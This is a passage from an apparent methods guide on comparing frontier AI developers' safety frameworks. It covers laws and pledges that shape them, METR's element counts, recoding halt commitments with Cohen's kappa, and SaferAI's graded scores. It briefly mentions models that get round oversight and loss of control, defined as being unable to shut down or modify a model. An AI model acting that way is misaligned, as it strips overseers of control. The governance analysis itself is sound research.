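- managing risks from internal use, including models that get round oversight

The law leaves the content largely to the company. It does not specify where to set a threshold, and its list contains no duty to halt development. SB 53 could therefore explain shared headings on thresholds or weight security among the companies it covers, but a shared promise to stop development needs another explanation. The first item on the list complicates this inference because it gives companies a legal reason to consider one another's practices.

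SB 53 also creates duties outside the framework. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it listed duties to publish transparency reports before releasing powerful new models, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers.

**New York's RAISE Act** imposes similar duties on large developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 of its policy, reposted by MarketNews, groups the act with SB 53 and the EU Code as rules that have begun to require published frameworks for catastrophic risks. The act requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California's deadline is 15 days. A framework with a 72-hour deadline may therefore be following New York, and one with a 15-day deadline is probably following California.

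**The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice**, published on 10 July 2025, is more detailed. The EU's AI Act binds every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Code is a voluntary way of showing compliance. Its signatories agree to write a framework that sets out:

- when they will run extra tests
- which tiers of risk they use and what makes a risk acceptable
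- what safeguards each tier calls for
- when they expect a model to reach a higher tier
- whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed
- who is responsible for managing the risks
- how they will update the framework

Unlike SB 53, the Code allows signatories to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic announced that it intended to sign, Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories send their full framework to the European Commission but may publish only a summary, so a comparison of the public texts may miss some commitments.

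President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the **Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities** at the White House on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in *AISN #83*, so an analyst could easily count it twice.

The two-page text does not require a framework. As webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports, it asks each company for four layers of control:

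- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) found no announced mechanism for enforcing it.

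The accord gives researchers a useful comparison because half of the twelve publishers signed it. If clauses on outside audits now spread among the six signatories but not among the others, the accord is a likely cause. That evidence would not be conclusive, since the signatories include most of the developers under the greatest public pressure, and that pressure could also explain the spread.

### Marking passages that share a source

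OpenAI's legal document shows how closely a framework can follow its sources. Its section headings on identifying, analysing and accepting systemic risk match commitments in the EU Code. Its definition of cyber offence repeats the Code's nearly word for word, including "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling". Its definition of loss of control follows the Code on being unable to "direct, modify, or shut down a model", and SB 53 on conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

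If another developer's compliance document borrowed the same definitions, a text comparison would find long matching passages even if neither company had read the other's document. Leaving out the compliance documents would not entirely solve this problem. Singhal quotes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's voluntary framework, published two months after the Code, on models that might interfere with operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations". The phrase may come from the Code or from an older common source, so its appearance in OpenAI's document is poor evidence that OpenAI copied Google DeepMind.

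The remedy is to add the laws and pledges to the collection. It should also include METR's 2023 proposal and the Seoul commitments, since OpenAI acknowledges METR's proposal as a source in its legal document. The analyst then compares every framework with these texts before comparing the frameworks with one another, labeling a matching passage "wording" if it repeats a source's words and "topic" if it covers a required topic in the company's own words. Each label should name the source and the clause.

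Dates limit which labels are possible. A passage cannot come from a law that nobody had drafted yet, so the analyst needs the dates of both the first public draft and the final text. Among the dated versions in the table, only Meta's 2.1 is later than the Joint Commitment. In some cases, company practice influenced the law. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* pointed out that most frontier developers were already doing versions of what the bill required. A clause on weight security that a company wrote in 2024 is more likely to have influenced SB 53 than to have come from it.

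The analyst can then compare the texts twice, once with every passage and once without those labeled "wording". If two frameworks are similar only in the first comparison, their common sources explain the match. Passages labeled "topic" should stay in both comparisons, because the company chose the words even though the subject was set by law. A shared detail that no source calls for, such as the same unusual exception, is much better evidence of imitation.

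The analyst should still include all of these passages when scoring presence or commitment strength. A promise a company makes because the law requires it is still a promise, and probably a firmer one than the company would have made voluntarily. The labels help explain why two frameworks agree, but they don't determine whether they do.

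## Counting common elements and checking the coding

The simplest way to compare the chosen documents is to list types of provision and record which frameworks contain each one, as METR's *Common Elements* does. Its counts depend on both what the companies wrote and the coder's rules, and a small change in a rule can move a company from "present" to "absent".

### How METR made its list

For the first edition, in August 2024, METR picked out eight themes common to the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and quoted the relevant passages under each. Magic had already published a policy, but METR mentioned it only in a footnote.

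In March 2025 METR extended the comparison to twelve companies. It split "halting development and deployment" into two elements, bringing the total to nine, and checked whether the newly added frameworks contained them. It also added a table of which companies had each element. In the December 2025 edition, METR repeated the comparison and set passages from the EU Code and SB 53 beside the companies' own. That edition seems to be the latest, so the counts describe the frameworks as they stood in late 2025.

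| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Companies added or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | xAI and NVIDIA added |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 11 | 12 | Cohere added |
| Procedure for updating the framework | 12 | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | xAI added |
| Timetable for tests | 9 | 9 | Meta added, xAI dropped |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | NVIDIA added |
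| Testing that brings out a model's full capability | 7 | 7 | None |

The March counts for the other two elements were nine for capability thresholds and eleven for security of model weights. In December, METR wrote that nearly every policy described capability thresholds.

Because the list came from the first three frameworks, those three have every element in the table, which inflates the totals. Among the nine companies that METR added later, five have conditions for halting development and four promise testing that brings out full capability. These lower figures better show how far the early approach spread. The list also leaves out any provision that only the later companies share.

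### Lists that come from outside the frameworks

Some researchers start with an outside standard instead. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues compare the frameworks with international risk management standards to find where the two agree, differ or could reinforce each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares five companies' frameworks with the measures in the EU Code. Stelling and colleagues use 65 criteria, which fall under four headings from risk management: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, wrote its list of components to advise companies on what a framework should contain.

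An outside standard can reveal something that every framework lacks, which METR's list can't do because it includes only elements that appeared in the first three frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), for example, notes that many frameworks do not explicitly link a model's capabilities to their potential real-world impact. The choice of standard partly explains why the same frameworks can look complete in one comparison and poor in another. On average, the seven elements in the table above appear in 82 per cent of the twelve frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues gave the same frameworks low scores and found their commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do.

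### Counts that change when the documents don't

Seven elements for each of twelve companies make 84 codes. METR recorded 64 as present in March 2025 and 69 in December, a rise from 76 to 82 per cent. This looks like modest convergence over nine months in which elements the frameworks include.

Some of the rise probably reflects a change in how METR read the documents. Six codes changed from absent to present and one from present to absent. Three of the six additions were for Cohere and NVIDIA, although METR's index lists no revision of either company's framework. Two of those three were NVIDIA's, for accountability and conditions for halting development. If METR had coded both companies in December as it had in March, the net rise would have been two codes instead of five.

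The xAI changes are different because xAI replaced a draft with a finished framework between the two editions. An analyst measuring change therefore has to code both versions of every document under the same rule, preferably at the same time. Comparing two published tables isn't enough, even when they come from the same organisation and use the same headings.

### Which wording counts

Developers use different names for capability thresholds. Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", Amazon uses "Critical Capability Thresholds", and Magic uses "red-line". A search for the phrase "capability threshold" would miss two of the three, so the coder has to classify each passage by its function rather than its wording.

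Deciding whether a passage contains a common element takes judgement. One of the passages that METR quotes as xAI's condition for halting deployment is a criterion for release, which requires the model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry on a test. The passage does not mention halting. METR's reading is reasonable, since a model that fails a release criterion presumably should not be released. But by the same logic, any acceptance test would count as a commitment to halt, including tests that a company can rewrite after a failure.

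Counting unfinished provisions as present is another problem. In its February 2025 draft, xAI gave its threshold on a virology test as "X%", with 15 per cent as an example, and wrote that such thresholds "could be used". METR counted xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds. In its policy, Magic gives two examples of safeguards it might use and promises to publish the full set later, which METR also counts as present. A third code, "deferred", would separate companies that have written a rule from those that have promised to write one.

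The coder also needs to decide whether the type of risk a safeguard addresses matters for the count. All twelve frameworks have safeguards on deployed models, but Cohere's framework is about risks to its business customers, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs. Its blocklists and classifiers are real safeguards but weak evidence that Cohere has joined the others in guarding against biological weapons. If the research question is about catastrophic risk, the coding rule should count only passages about such risks.

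### What silence means

In March 2025, Naver was the only company for which METR found no provision on the security of model weights. Naver may still protect its weights. METR warns that it may have overlooked relevant passages, that companies may keep separate compliance documents, and that other policies may cover parts of accountability.

Coding an element as "absent" should mean only that the coder searched the whole document and did not find it. This definition works for a study of written commitments, but it can't support claims about how companies behave.

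Searching the whole document matters because provisions appear under unexpected headings. For example, G42 promises an annual external review of its framework, and METR quotes this promise under updating, not accountability. A coder who looked only in the section on governance could miss it.

### How a broad element produces unanimity

METR defines accountability as intentions to implement "both internal and external oversight mechanisms". The element covers assigning responsibility, making staff comply, allowing outside scrutiny and publishing safety information. In practice, METR seems to accept any one of these. The passage it quotes from Naver describes a research centre, a working group and the board, all inside the company.

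With so many ways to qualify, a company is unlikely to fail. Anthropic and NVIDIA get the same code for different measures. Anthropic's policy at the time promised to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company had followed its main procedures. NVIDIA described internal teams with authority to intervene in development and reviews that include interviews with engineers.

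Narrower questions, applied to the passages that METR quotes under accountability, give very different counts:

| Question | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Does the company describe any oversight or disclosure? | 12 of 12 |
| Does it promise to publish information about its test results? | 5 of 12 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon) |
| Does it promise an outside review of its compliance with its own policy? | 1 of 12 (Anthropic) |

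A broad element can also hide a weakened commitment. Accountability, for example, is coded as "present" in both versions of OpenAI's framework that METR quoted in 2025. In the version quoted in March, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations. In the version quoted in December, it promises outside testing only if it decides that a release warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible".

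The count for halting also depends on how the element is defined. If METR had kept development and deployment together as a single element and accepted a condition for halting either, the December count would be eleven of twelve, with only Cohere missing. If it had required conditions for halting both, the count would be six.

The broadest common element is the existence of a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares Chinese, European and American state rules and describes "emerging global convergence" around the use of frameworks. Governments may be choosing the same instrument, but the comparison doesn't show whether the frameworks companies write in response will resemble one another.

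### Recoding one element

METR defines conditions for halting development as "commitments to halt model development" if dangerous capabilities emerge before adequate safeguards are in place. In December it found such commitments in the frameworks of eight developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

A stricter rule requires an explicit promise to stop, pause or not continue development under some stated condition. Six of the eight meet this rule in the passages that METR quotes. Microsoft, for instance, writes that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment". G42 writes that development "must be paused" if it cannot achieve the necessary level of security.

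The passage from Google DeepMind describes when a model poses an acceptable risk for further development, and introduces the criteria with "if, for example". A reader can infer that the company would stop if the risk were unacceptable, but the passage does not commit it to stopping. The criteria are also only examples, so a model that fails them could still pose an acceptable risk. NVIDIA refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which describes an ability to pause but does not commit the company to using it or specify who decides when a pause is necessary.

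| | Explicit promise | No explicit promise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR: present | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| METR: absent | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The two codings agree on ten of the twelve companies, or 83 per cent. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because two coders who assigned codes at random would still match on some companies. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between coders, corrects for this:

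κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coding uses "present" and "absent":

Pₒ = (6 + 4) / 12 = 0.83

Pₑ = (8/12 × 6/12) + (4/12 × 6/12) = 0.33 + 0.17 = 0.50

κ = (0.83 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.67

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The codings therefore achieved two-thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance.

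The choice of rule also affects the apparent trend. By METR's count, the number of frameworks with conditions for halting development rose from seven to eight between March and December. Under the stricter rule it was six both times, because that rule excludes NVIDIA's framework, which was the one added, and Google DeepMind's in both months. The Google DeepMind passage quoted in March said only that the company's response "may involve" putting development on hold.

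METR's quotations leave out parts of the frameworks, so someone working from the full texts might find an explicit promise missing from the quotations. The example is therefore a better test of the rule than of the companies.

### What kappa leaves out

Kappa doesn't measure which coding is better. METR's reading is better for finding which companies discuss halting development at all, and the stricter one for finding which have promised to do it. Coders can also agree perfectly while using a bad rule. If both counted any mention of a responsible team as accountability, they would agree on all twelve companies but learn very little.

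Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the disagreements. Here they all go the same way, with METR coding "present" where the stricter rule gives "absent". This suggests that the rules differ, since careless coding would more likely produce errors in both directions. Kappa is usually used to check whether two people applying the same rule get the same answer, and a low value then means that the rule was unclear or someone misapplied it. The table of codes is therefore more informative than the statistic. The analyst should publish both and name the disputed companies, because a dispute over Google DeepMind matters more to most readers than one over a company far from the frontier.

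With twelve documents, a single decision can change kappa a lot. OpenAI's instruction to "halt further development" appears in a table of safeguard guidelines. A coder who thought a guideline was not a promise would exclude it, which would lower kappa from 0.67 to 0.53. Accepting Google DeepMind's passage and excluding only NVIDIA's would instead raise kappa from 0.67 to 0.82.

Kappa also stops being useful for elements that nearly every framework has. Suppose one coder finds accountability in all twelve frameworks and another finds it in eleven. They agree on 92 per cent of the frameworks, but the agreement expected by chance is also 92 per cent, so kappa is zero. If both coders find it in all twelve, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. For such an element, the analyst should report the raw agreement, and should probably consider whether the element is too broad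 to be worth coding.

### What a presence count is good for

Citing the nine elements as proof of an industry standard goes further than METR does. METR cautions that "each policy is unique and reflects a distinct approach to AI risk management". It notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise domain-specific risks instead of focusing only on catastrophes, and that xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmarks far more than most other developers.

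The count is more useful for finding differences than for proving similarity. If a framework has no provision on halting, it has no halt commitment to compare with those in other frameworks. A count can therefore refute a claim that all developers have committed in writing to some practice.

Counting also helps regulators see where a legal duty would be new. Only seven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment to test for a model's full capability, so requiring such testing would demand more change from the industry, at least on paper, than requiring companies to update their frameworks. If coders apply the same rule to dated versions of the frameworks, they can see whether a provision spread after a law or pledge. Counting takes little time, since two people could code a dozen documents for one element in a few days, then score only the clauses they find for commitment strength.

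### A codebook entry

The entry below states the stricter rule as instructions for someone who has not seen the first coder's results. It covers only whether a framework promises to halt development, and deliberately leaves out how demanding the trigger is and what exceptions apply.

| Field | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Element | Promise to halt development |
| Question | Does the company promise to stop, pause or not continue developing a model under a stated condition? |
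| Text to read | The whole framework, including tables, footnotes and appendices, in the version listed for the study. Ignore blog posts and other policies. |
| Risk | The condition must concern a severe risk, or missing tests or safeguards for such a risk. |
| Action | Accept "halt", "stop", "pause", "not train" and equivalents. A promise that covers only release or deployment does not count. |
| Condition | Accept any stated condition, even a vague one. "When necessary" alone is not a condition. |
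| Binding words | Accept "will", "must", "shall", "commit to" and "only if". Accept a direct instruction in a table of safeguards. Reject "may", "could", "aim to" and "consider". |
| Present | One passage, or several that clearly refer to one another, meets all the tests above. |
| Deferred | The company promises to write such a rule later, and no other passage qualifies as present. |
| Absent | Neither of the above. |
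| Exceptions | Copy any exception into the notes, but do not change the code because of it. |
| Example of present | Microsoft: "we will pause development and deployment" if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk. |
| Examples of absent | NVIDIA: "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Amazon: "we will not deploy the model", which covers only deployment. |
| Record | Company, version, date, page, exact quotation, code, and a sentence of explanation if the decision was close. |

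Two coders should code the full documents independently and compare results only when both have finished. If they disagree because one of them missed a passage, they can correct the code. If they disagree about what the rule means, they should rewrite the rule and apply the new wording to every framework, including those they had agreed on. They should report their level of agreement from before discussion, since discussion can bring almost any pair of coders to 100 per cent.

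## Scoring how strongly each framework commits its author

A yes-or-no code records a firm promise and a loose one in the same way. Graded rating is meant to capture the difference by scoring how fully each framework meets a list of requirements. The most detailed example is the December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues for SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. Its overall scores for the twelve frameworks run from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Low scores this close together could mean that developers have settled on the same weak commitments, or that their frameworks have little in common except what they leave out.

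### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI gives each of its four dimensions (risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and risk governance) a quarter of the total. Within each dimension, it weights the criteria by how important it thinks they are. Every criterion has a checklist. For risk tolerance, for instance, the scorers look for a statement of the most harm the company is willing to accept in each area of risk. They then choose one of seven scores:

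| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with few details |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Addressed in comprehensive detail |
| 100% | Meets the highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at the ends because SaferAI wanted to distinguish a bare mention from no mention. Besides detail, the scores also reflect wording. A company that says it "will" do something scores higher than one that says it "may consider" it, because vague wording makes it harder for outsiders to examine a plan before the danger arrives.

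Scores on a single criterion can range from zero to 100 per cent. On how often companies test their models, Anthropic gets 100 per cent because its framework sets intervals by both time and computing power. Naver gets 90 per cent for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. OpenAI, which comes second overall, gets zero, as do five other companies.

One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency and sound reasoning. SaferAI published a quotation, an explanation and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores (65 criteria for twelve companies), so readers can find exactly where they disagree.

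### The results and the peer ceiling

| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
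| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Median | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Peer ceiling | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 | 54 |

The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary framework that combines the best provisions from all twelve. To compute it, SaferAI takes the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion and applies the usual weights. In risk identification, the best available provisions earn 63 per cent for classifying known risks, 10 per cent for finding unknown ones and 49 per cent for modelling how risks lead to harm. The weights are 40, 20 and 40 per cent:

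0.4 × 63 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 49 = 47

No single company scores above 32 per cent in that dimension. The imaginary framework does better partly because it includes elements from companies that score poorly elsewhere. Cohere comes last overall but has the highest score for deciding which risks to tackle first. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top scorer is a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

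The overall ceiling of 54 per cent is three times the median, so companies could write much stronger frameworks using only provisions that a competitor has already published. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow risk committees and internal audits from banking or aviation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem there may be adoption, since good practices exist but few companies use them. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, and they suggest that good practices for it may not exist yet.

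The ceiling probably overstates what is feasible. A small company can promise more if it is unlikely to build a model dangerous enough to test the promise. Taking the highest of twelve scores also tends to select scores that were too generous. The gap between the ceiling and the median can also shrink because a leader deletes a provision.

### Why a small spread may only reflect silence

The twelve overall scores add up to 229, so the mean is 19.1. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 737, which gives the standard deviation:

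σ = √(737 / 12) = 7.8

How far apart the frameworks appear depends on how hard the test is. The standard deviation is only 7.8 points on the original scale of 0 to 100. If we rescale every score so that the peer ceiling of 54 becomes 100, meaning "as good as the best existing provisions", the median becomes 33 and the standard deviation almost doubles to 14.5.

A bigger problem is that more than three-fifths of the individual scores record silence or a bare mention. Of the 780 scores, 331 are zero and another 156 are 10 per cent. On three criteria all twelve companies score zero, so the standard deviation is also zero and the companies appear to agree perfectly. One of these criteria is a numerical risk tolerance that combines the probability and severity of harm, and none of the companies has one.

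xAI and NVIDIA both score 16 per cent overall, which makes their frameworks look interchangeable. They have the same score on 27 of the 65 criteria, but on 23 of those 27 both score zero. Averaged over all the criteria without weights, their scores differ by about 16 points, as much as either company's total. NVIDIA is much stronger on tracking risks, for instance, and xAI on protecting employees who report problems. An average hides these differences because strengths in one place cancel weaknesses in another.

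In Holzinger's environmental data, too, some pairs of countries looked alike because neither had a policy. An analyst using ratings should therefore publish the share of zeros alongside the standard deviation, and compare two frameworks only on criteria that at least one of them addresses.

Even a carefully measured spread in scores describes only one date, so measuring change requires comparable scores from a second. SaferAI's first ratings, from October 2024, aren't comparable with the 2025 study's scores because they drew on all of a company's public documents, including research papers, while the 2025 study used only frameworks. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The 2025 scores could serve as a baseline if the later ones follow the same rules and cover the same companies.

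### How weights move a ranking

Equal weights for the four dimensions are a choice, and a reasonable person could choose otherwise. Someone who thinks that safeguards matter more than the paperwork around them might give risk treatment 40 per cent of the total and the other three dimensions 20 per cent each. Meta and Google DeepMind would then score:

Meta: 0.2 × (23 + 27 + 15) + 0.4 × 20 = 21.0

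Google DeepMind: 0.2 × (22 + 21 + 12) + 0.4 × 27 = 21.8

| Developer | Equal weights | Treatment at 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.3 | 35.6 |
| OpenAI | 33.3 | 34.2 |
| G42 | 24.3 | 24.2 |
| Meta | 21.3 | 21.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 20.5 | 21.8 |
| Microsoft | 18.3 | 20.2 |

Google DeepMind moves ahead of Meta once risk treatment counts for about a third of the total. Lower in the ranking, NVIDIA overtakes xAI.

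Some of the ranking is the same whatever weights the dimensions get. Anthropic scores at least as high as nine of its eleven competitors, all but OpenAI and Meta, in all four dimensions, so no weighting could put any of the nine ahead of it. OpenAI scores higher than Meta in every dimension, so it also ranks above Meta under any weighting. Such results are quick to check for and deserve more confidence than the exact ranks.

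The weights within each dimension matter more to anyone studying a particular commitment. SaferAI's criterion on halting counts for 20 per cent of a group that makes up 65 per cent of one dimension, or 3.25 per cent of the total. No company scores above 50 per cent on it, so a developer could delete its halt commitment and lose at most 1.6 points from its overall score. Overall scores could stay level for years while developers dropped the commitments that sceptics worry about most, so a study of halting needs the score for that criterion alone.

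### Other ratings and rubrics

The Future of Life Institute judges companies more broadly. The July 2026 edition of its index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, only one of which is about safety frameworks. Seven outside experts grade the domains in their own fields from A+ to F, and the institute averages their grades. It sets no fixed weights within a domain, so each expert decides what matters most. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation as they can with SaferAI's scores.

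Anthropic came first overall with 2.66 points out of a possible 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The framework grades for the five companies that had published one were B- (Anthropic), C+ (OpenAI), C (Google DeepMind), C- (Meta) and D (xAI). Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud had no framework but still received a D- because reviewers gave them some credit for their dedicated safety teams, so even the institute's framework grades don't depend only on the text.

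AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies on what they were doing about safety and what they had made public. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it in September 2025, so its figures are useful only for the period before that. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the site's final version, Stein-Perlman expressed reservations about the numbers and regarded the site mostly as a collection of information, but still considered the numbers "much better than nothing". One reader asked what a score of 100 per cent, or 37 per cent, meant. That is a fair question about any rating, and SaferAI's table of levels only partly resolves it, since "moderately addressed" still needs interpreting.

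Stelling and colleagues explain that two other proposals offer criteria but do not apply them. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung's 2024 rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F. In the same year, Titus proposed nine broad criteria, including clarity and robustness, in a piece for the Federation of American Scientists.

| Rating or rubric | What it judges | Scale | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
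| SaferAI | Text of twelve frameworks | 0–100% on 65 criteria | Updated July 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine companies | A+ to F in six domains | Latest edition July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | Companies' actions and public information | Percentages | Unmaintained since September 2025 |
| Alaga and colleagues | Frameworks | A to F on seven criteria | Proposed 2024 |
| Titus | Frameworks | Nine broad criteria | Proposed 2024 |

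Broad criteria can catch faults that a checklist misses. METR found a procedure for updating the framework in every document it examined, yet Titus criticised the early frameworks for lacking clear mechanisms for regular updates, according to Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*. But two people can easily disagree about whether a document is "clear", so SaferAI broke such qualities into specific practices. SaferAI expects that a framework scoring well on its criteria would also do well on the broader rubrics.

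### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI gives Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. The Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind above Meta, as it did in the previous edition of its ranking. Fortune (2025) reported that few grades in that previous edition were above a C for any company.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in what the ratings measure. Theirs covers only the frameworks, and Meta's framework describes in more detail than Google DeepMind's how the company models risks and watches for new ones after release. Google DeepMind's leaves more to discretion, with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other ratings also count safety research and published information about models, where Google DeepMind does better than Meta.

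This explains most of the gap in AI Lab Watch, but it can't be the full explanation, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still grade Google DeepMind above Meta in a framework domain that uses SaferAI's four headings and draws on its evidence. The reviewers read newer versions of both frameworks and could choose what to emphasise. They praised Google DeepMind for matching its security measures to levels defined by RAND, a research institute. SaferAI also scores Google DeepMind highly for this, but its fixed weights limit how much one strength can contribute. The reviewers also thought Meta dealt inadequately with chemical and biological risks.

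SaferAI and the institute's reviewers rank the five companies with frameworks similarly, putting nine of the ten possible pairs in the same order. Their agreement only weakly confirms either ranking, though, because the reviewers used SaferAI's evidence.

Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings is also too small to mean much, so the two companies are better reported as level. The criterion on explaining why a framework leaves out certain risks counts for 5 per cent of the total, and Google DeepMind gets 10 per cent on it. If the scorers had chosen 25 per cent, the next level up, Google DeepMind's overall score would have risen by 0.75 points, about the size of Meta's lead.

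### Objections to SaferAI's method

SaferAI acknowledges that the boundaries between levels leave room for judgement. Magic promises to test its models every quarter and gets 50 per cent for frequency, while Microsoft gets 75 per cent for promising to test at least every six months. The checklist also covers tests triggered by growth in computing power and reasons for the interval, so the scores may be consistent, but a reader who cared mainly about frequency would score Magic higher. SaferAI responds that several researchers reviewed every score and that it published its reasoning. However, the reviewers were checking existing scores, which is a weaker test than having two people score the same framework independently and produces no measure of agreement such as Cohen's kappa.

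Companies have a stronger objection to the benchmark, which Campos and colleagues built largely from practices in aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Those industries had decades to learn from accidents, and some of the methods SaferAI looks for may not yet exist for AI. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They chose a demanding standard because regulators and investors may expect AI companies to offer the same assurance as other dangerous industries.

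That makes the benchmark useful for finding gaps but its absolute scores easy to misread. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge earlier scored companies against 42 policies from a British government document on emerging safety practices, and the best company scored 82 per cent. The companies' ranking depends less on the choice of list, since a harder list lowers every company's score, though not always equally.

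SaferAI also scores whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process would work. A company can get a good score for a clear capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI replies that judging quality would require internal documents and test data. News coverage can miss this limit. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) said 100 per cent meant a company had implemented its measures "in an exemplary fashion". SaferAI's own description of the scale encourages this misreading by referring to "implementation", although the scorers saw only what companies had written.

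Finally, SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it graded. That framework, from the Emirati company G42, comes third with 24 per cent, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. SaferAI discloses its role several times and publishes the reasons for G42's scores, so outsiders can check them. But even fair scorers would probably give high marks to a framework their own organisation had helped write, because it would reflect their own ideas about what a framework should contain.

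Removing G42 has little effect on the study's general findings. The median stays at 18 per cent, and the peer ceiling falls by about a point and a half. G42's third place is less secure because it depends heavily on governance. If we leave that dimension out and weight the other three equally, G42 drops to fifth. An independent group should rescore its framework before anyone holds it up as a model for larger companies.

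### Scoring a single clause

Even on a single criterion, SaferAI's score combines detail with firmness. Four companies get 50 per cent for defining the safeguards on deployed models, but for different reasons. Anthropic and G42 have left part of their plans unwritten. Anthropic describes the safeguards for one tier of models in detail but gives only the intended outcomes for the next, and G42 covers its first three levels but not the fourth. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written plans but not committed to following them. OpenAI lists "potential safeguards", and Google DeepMind lists measures that it "may include".

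To measure commitment strength, an analyst can score the parts of a clause separately on the scale of 0 to 4 used earlier. The clause earns one point for each of these:

- a binding verb, such as "will" or "must"
- a trigger that an outsider could check
- a specific required action
- no exception that lets the company decide otherwise

A clause without a binding verb shouldn't score above 1, however precise the rest of it is, because the company has not promised anything. Under this rule, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's lists of safeguards score at most 1. Anthropic and G42 lose the point for a specific action at the tiers they left unfinished, but they can still earn the other three points.

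The analyst should publish the scores for the four parts as well as the total, because two developers with a total of 3 may fall short in different ways. One may have a vague trigger, and the other may have an exception for competitors.

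## Detecting shared wording with text-reuse methods

An analyst who reads frameworks clause by clause can easily miss a sentence that one company took from another. Software can compare every passage in one framework with every passage in the others and list the pairs that share wording. Political scientists use such text-reuse methods to trace copied language through laws and treaties. The methods are good at finding borrowed sentences but much worse at showing that the borrower changed "will" to "may", the kind of change that matters most in a safety framework.

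### Copied text in American laws

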